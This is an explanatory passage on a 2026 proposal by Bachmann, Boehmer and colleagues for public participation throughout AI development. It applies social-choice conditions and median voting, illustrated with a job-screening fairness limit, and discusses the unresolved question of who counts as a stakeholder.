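Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose that the public should help control AI throughout its development, not only when a company collects feedback on a finished model. People could help decide whether to build a system for a particular purpose, which data to use, how to label it, what the system should aim for and whether it is ready to release. They could also influence what information it uses after release. For example, people could reject a farm robot entirely before anyone asked which fan setting they preferred.

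Bachmann and colleagues treat an AI system as a voting rule that turns a request and the preferences of stakeholders into an answer, so they can test it against conditions from social choice theory. Participation, for example, requires that nobody gets a worse answer because they stated their preferences. Anonymity requires the system to treat all stakeholders alike, but a system that ignored them all would pass. Some people may also deserve more influence than others because the system affects them more. These tests check only how well a system responds to the stakeholders on its list, so they can't detect that someone is missing from it.

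One of their suggestions is to use the median, the middle value in a ranked list, when stakeholders disagree about a numerical limit. Suppose people must agree on the largest acceptable gap between a job-screening program's rejection rates for equally qualified men and women. Three employers propose limits of 8, 8 and 10 percentage points, and two applicants' groups propose 2 each. The median is 8. If the employer who proposed 10 tried to gain influence by proposing 50 instead, the median would still be 8. But if two more applicants' groups joined and also proposed 2, the median would fall to 2.

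The median therefore resists exaggeration well, but the limit still depends on who takes part. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone the system affects as a stakeholder, and suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent people who lack technical knowledge. They acknowledge that they haven't specified exactly who the stakeholders are or how much weight each should have. They propose deciding the weights democratically, perhaps through a council advised by experts. Someone would still have to appoint the council and decide whether any of its members should represent animals such as hens.
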